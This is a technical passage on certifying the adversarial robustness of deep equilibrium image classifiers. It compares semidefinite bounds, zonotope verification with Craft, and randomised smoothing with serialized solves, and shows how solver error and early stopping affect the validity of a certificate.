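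They also tried two variants, one that computes a single Lipschitz constant for the whole network and one that encloses all possible outputs in an ellipsoid. The table shows results for one network with 87 state variables on the first 100 MNIST test images.

| Permitted change | Lipschitz constant | Ellipsoid | Direct bound on lead | Survived PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.1 | 91% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
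| Max norm, 0.01 | 24% | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| Max norm, 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 82% |
| Max norm, 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing time | 1,500 s in total | 500 s per image | up to 1,350 s per image | not given |

In the first two rows, the direct bound certifies every image except one digit, which the network already misclassifies. For the max norm, the semidefinite Lipschitz constant was about 110. The monotone bound gave 820 and certified no images at a perturbation limit of 0.01.

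The direct method solves one optimization problem for each of the nine rival classes, and each takes about 150 seconds on a laptop. The matrix in each problem has one row for each input and state variable plus one more, which makes 872 rows for this network. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit of their solver at about 5,000 rows. A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 rows for its input variables, and the state variables of a convolutional DEQ can easily need more than the remaining 1,900.

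### Following a set of states through the solver

Müller and colleagues developed a cheaper way to keep track of how variables move together. Their verifier, Craft, represents a set of states as a zonotope, in which each variable is a centre plus multiples of shared error terms between −1 and 1. In their small network, write the inputs as x₁ = 0.2 + 0.05ν₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.05ν₂. The equilibria are then

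z₁ = 0.1231 + 0.0115ν₁ + 0.0077ν₂

z₂ = 0.0846 − 0.0077ν₁ + 0.0115ν₂

Subtracting them gives a lead of 0.0385 + 0.0192ν₁ − 0.0038ν₂, which is never below 0.0154. The shared terms partly cancel in the subtraction, so the proof succeeds even though it failed with the tightest box.

Craft has to find such a set without knowing the equilibria. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the solver's initial state.
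2. Apply one solver step to the whole set of states and the whole input region, rounding the result outwards so that it contains every true result.
3. Repeat until the new set lies inside the previous one.
4. Apply further steps to tighten the set, then pass it through the readout.

The third step is enough to prove that the set contains the equilibrium. If one solver step maps a set into itself, a solver that starts inside the set stays inside. Since the solver converges to the unique equilibrium and the set includes its boundary, the equilibrium must also lie inside. The extra solver steps in the fourth step are safe because a solver step leaves the equilibrium unchanged, so the resulting set still contains it.

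Conventional program analysis merges the sets from successive passes through the loop because it covers all the states a program might visit, but certification depends only on the final states. On the small network, this analysis gives an output range that includes zero, so it cannot certify the prediction.

Checking whether one zonotope lies inside another is the difficult computation. An exact check is intractable in high dimensions, and a known approximation takes time proportional to about the sixth power of the number of state variables. Craft limits each set to as many shared error terms as there are variables, plus one independent term per variable. It can then express the new error terms as combinations of the old ones and test whether the coefficients are small enough, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. The test may reject a set that does lie inside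 the other, but it never accepts one that doesn't.

Müller and colleagues report that Craft is about a hundred times as fast as earlier verifiers for monotone DEQs, handles networks ten times as large and achieves certified accuracies 25% higher.

### Randomised smoothing

The methods so far need a layer with a known form, and their certificates cover the deployed prediction only if the equilibrium is unique. Randomised smoothing has neither requirement. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. The certificate applies to this vote, not to a single run of the DEQ.

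Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class. Moving the input by δ shifts the cloud of noise. Among all classifiers with the same p, the one that suffers most from this shift splits the input space along a plane perpendicular to δ. Even in that case, the winning class keeps a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which gives the certified ℓ2 radius

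R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. In practice p is unknown, so the method counts votes over perhaps 10,000 copies and uses a lower confidence limit on p. This leaves a chance, usually set at 0.1% per image, that the certificate is wrong.

Certifying a DEQ's prediction with 10,000 noisy copies of an image requires 10,000 equilibrium solves. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took 12.89 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 88.33 seconds per ImageNet image. Because noisy copies of one image have similar equilibria, the paper's method starts each solve from the state found for an earlier copy, and the solve then needs only one to three steps.

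This shortcut makes the votes depend on each other, which invalidates the confidence limit. In the extreme case of a solver that returns its starting state, all 10,000 votes would repeat the first one. Gao and colleagues correct for this as follows:

1. Count the serialized votes for the winning class.
2. Choose some of the noisy copies at random and solve them again from zero with the full number of steps.
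3. From these, compute an upper confidence limit on the share of winning votes that the full solver would have given to another class.
4. Remove that share from the count, then compute p and R from what remains.

The correction works because the full solver's votes are independent of each other. The procedure needs only a safe lower limit on how many of them went to the winning class, so it doesn't have to compute them all. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 votes agree and the rechecks show that at most 2% of those 9,500 are disputed. The count falls to 9,310, and with σ = 0.5 the radius falls from about 0.79 to 0.71.

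### What smoothing achieves on images

The table compares the two procedures on multiscale DEQs from the same study. The noise level is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for ImageNet. "Independent" means that every solve starts from zero.

| Data and model | Solves | Steps | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | Independent | 30 | 62% | 38% | 22% | 3.08 |
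| CIFAR-10, small | Serialized | 3 | 60% | 38% | 21% | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10, large | Independent | 30 | 67% | 45% | 23% | 12.89 |
| CIFAR-10, large | Independent | 5 | 50% | 32% | 15% | 2.59 |
| CIFAR-10, large | Serialized | 3 | 66% | 45% | 23% | 2.55 |
| ImageNet, small | Independent | 14 | 45% | 39% | 33% | 88.33 |
| ImageNet, small | Serialized | 3 | 44% | 39% | 33% | 27.48 |

Serialized solves take between two thirds and four fifths less time than independent ones, with almost no loss in certified accuracy. On the large CIFAR-10 model, stopping independent solves after five steps takes as long as serializing them, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is 13 percentage points lower. A ResNet-110, an ordinary deep network, had a certified accuracy of 41% at that radius under the same training and evaluation, so the DEQ is at least competitive.

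The serialized results at larger radii are less trustworthy. In the appendix's calculation, which uses 1,000 rechecked copies, the upper limit on the disputed share is 0.76% even if all the copies agree. This caps the radius at about 1.2 when σ is 0.5. Yet in the main results, 11% of CIFAR-10 images are certified at a radius of 1.5 for the large model. Certifying that radius would take at least 5,600 rechecks, even with perfect agreement, so either the experiments used more rechecks or these figures are too high.

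Adding more noise allows certification at larger radii but lowers accuracy. For the large CIFAR-10 model with independent solves, certified accuracy at radius zero is 86% with σ = 0.12 and 48% with σ = 1, but the σ = 0.12 model certifies no inputs at a radius of 0.5. Training on attacked images can reduce this trade-off. It raised the small model's certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22% to 30% without lowering it at radius zero.

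Gao and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifier with a version of PGD that averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input. At a radius of 0.5, the large serialized model kept 60% accuracy under the strongest version of the attack, compared with a certified accuracy of 45%, and no certified image changed class. At a radius of 1.5, accuracy under attack fell from 61% with one copy per gradient to 49% with 16. Accuracy was still falling at 16 copies, so part of the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is probably due to a weak attack.

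Smoothing certifies far more images than Lipschitz bounds do in the ℓ2 norm. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the best Lipschitz-bounded model certified 36% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.42, while smoothing certified 45% at the larger radius of 0.5. (Their comparison table lists 56% for smoothing at 0.28, which can't be from the same run as the 54% at 0.25 in their main table.) However, the Lipschitz guarantee is certain and needs only one solve, while smoothing's is very likely to hold and needs thousands.

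Smoothing guarantees little against pixel-wise attacks. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of only 2.3/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, and a radius of 1.0 on a 224 × 224 colour image covers less than 1/255. CerDEQ's 35.28% at 8/255 is therefore a much stronger guarantee than it first appears beside the ℓ2 figures.

### Smoothing an unconverged solver

Because smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, its proof doesn't require the solver to converge. The large CIFAR-10 model with a single independent solver step certifies 19% of images at a radius of 0.25. The state after one step is far from equilibrium, but the certificate is still valid for the one-step classifier's vote.

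The serialized method's guarantee is also relative to its reference, the full solver capped at 30 or 14 steps. If the full solver stops before reaching the equilibrium, the guarantee covers the vote over those capped solves but not the equilibrium itself. If an image has several equilibria and a serialized solve reaches a different one from the full solver, the rechecks count this as a disagreement.

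The certificate also requires the deployed system to predict by the same noisy vote, since the DEQ's answer on the clean image has no guarantee. The base prediction for each noisy copy must also not depend on the other copies. A solver that stops based on the average residual of a batch violates this condition, even when every solve starts from zero.

### From the exact equilibrium to the returned state

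The margin, interval, semidefinite and zonotope certificates all concern the exact equilibrium. Müller and colleagues explicitly assume in their examples that the solver converges to machine precision. For a monotone DEQ, certifying the exact equilibrium makes the proof independent of the choice of solver, but the proof may not hold if the solver stops early.

A correct certificate for the exact equilibrium can fail for the state the solver returns, as the small network shows. At x = (0.08, 0.5), the exact equilibrium puts class 0 ahead by 0.0077. The lead changes by at most 0.4 per unit of input, so the margin certificate covers a radius of 0.019. This includes the square of inputs reached by changing each coordinate by up to 0.01. If plain iteration starts from zero and stops after two evaluations, it returns the state (0.083, 0.069), which puts class 1 ahead by 0.014. Class 1 stays ahead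 throughout the square, so the program gives the wrong class for every input in it.

Adding the solver's error to the calculation closes this gap. Let m̂ be the lead computed from the returned state on the clean input, c the difference between the two classes' readout rows, and L_z the Lipschitz constant of the state. Suppose the returned state is within E₀ of the equilibrium on the clean input and within E on every permitted input. The program's lead can fall because the equilibrium moves and because either solve is inexact. The prediction is safe if

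m̂ > ‖c‖(L_z‖δ‖ + E₀ + E)

so the certified radius becomes

(m̂/‖c‖ − E₀ − E)/L_z

The error counts twice because the clean solve may overstate the lead and the perturbed solve may understate it.

If the solver stops on the original input (0.2, 0.5) once the residual falls below 0.003, and returns the result of applying the layer once more, the monotone bound from the previous section puts the returned state within 0.0031 of the equilibrium. Six evaluations give m̂ = 0.0416. With ‖c‖ = 1.414 and L_z = 0.283, the radius is 0.082, which is smaller than the 0.096 for the exact equilibrium but still covers the square of ±0.05. With a tolerance of 0.01, the two error terms would reduce the lead too much for the proof to succeed.

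The max-norm networks of Jafarpour and colleagues allow the same step. Damped iteration with factor τ changes the state by τ times the residual and contracts with factor 1 − τ(1 − μ), for μ between 0 and 1. Dividing the size of the step by 1 minus that factor cancels τ and gives

‖z − z*‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖∞/(1 − μ)

For interval and zonotope certificates, one can widen the final set by this amount in every coordinate before applying the readout. In the failed example, μ is 0.6 and the residual after two evaluations is 0.016, so each variable could be off by as much as 0.040. The lead could then be off by as much as 0.079, much more than its computed value of 0.014, so the corrected test would not certify the example.

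The bound E has to hold for every input in the region, while a residual measured on the clean image covers only that image. One solution is to check the residual at run time for every input and abstain when it exceeds the tolerance. The certificate then promises that no permitted change produces a different class, though an attacker may still cause an abstention. The other solution is to prove in advance that the cap is high enough. For a contraction with factor κ, K evaluations from zero leave an error of at most

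κᴷ‖f(0, x)‖/(1 − κ)

and the largest value of ‖f(0, x)‖ over the region is easy to bound. This is practical only if κ is well below 1: with κ = 0.99, even a thousand evaluations leave a factor of 0.004 in front of ‖f(0, x)‖.

A certificate must allow separately for floating-point rounding, because the computer rounds the residual, the readout and the certificate itself. Interval methods can round every bound outwards with little extra computation. A semidefinite solver returns only an approximate optimum, so a strict proof must check its answer separately. Rounding errors are usually tiny in double precision, but a system running in 16-bit arithmetic may never reach a residual small enough for the certificate.
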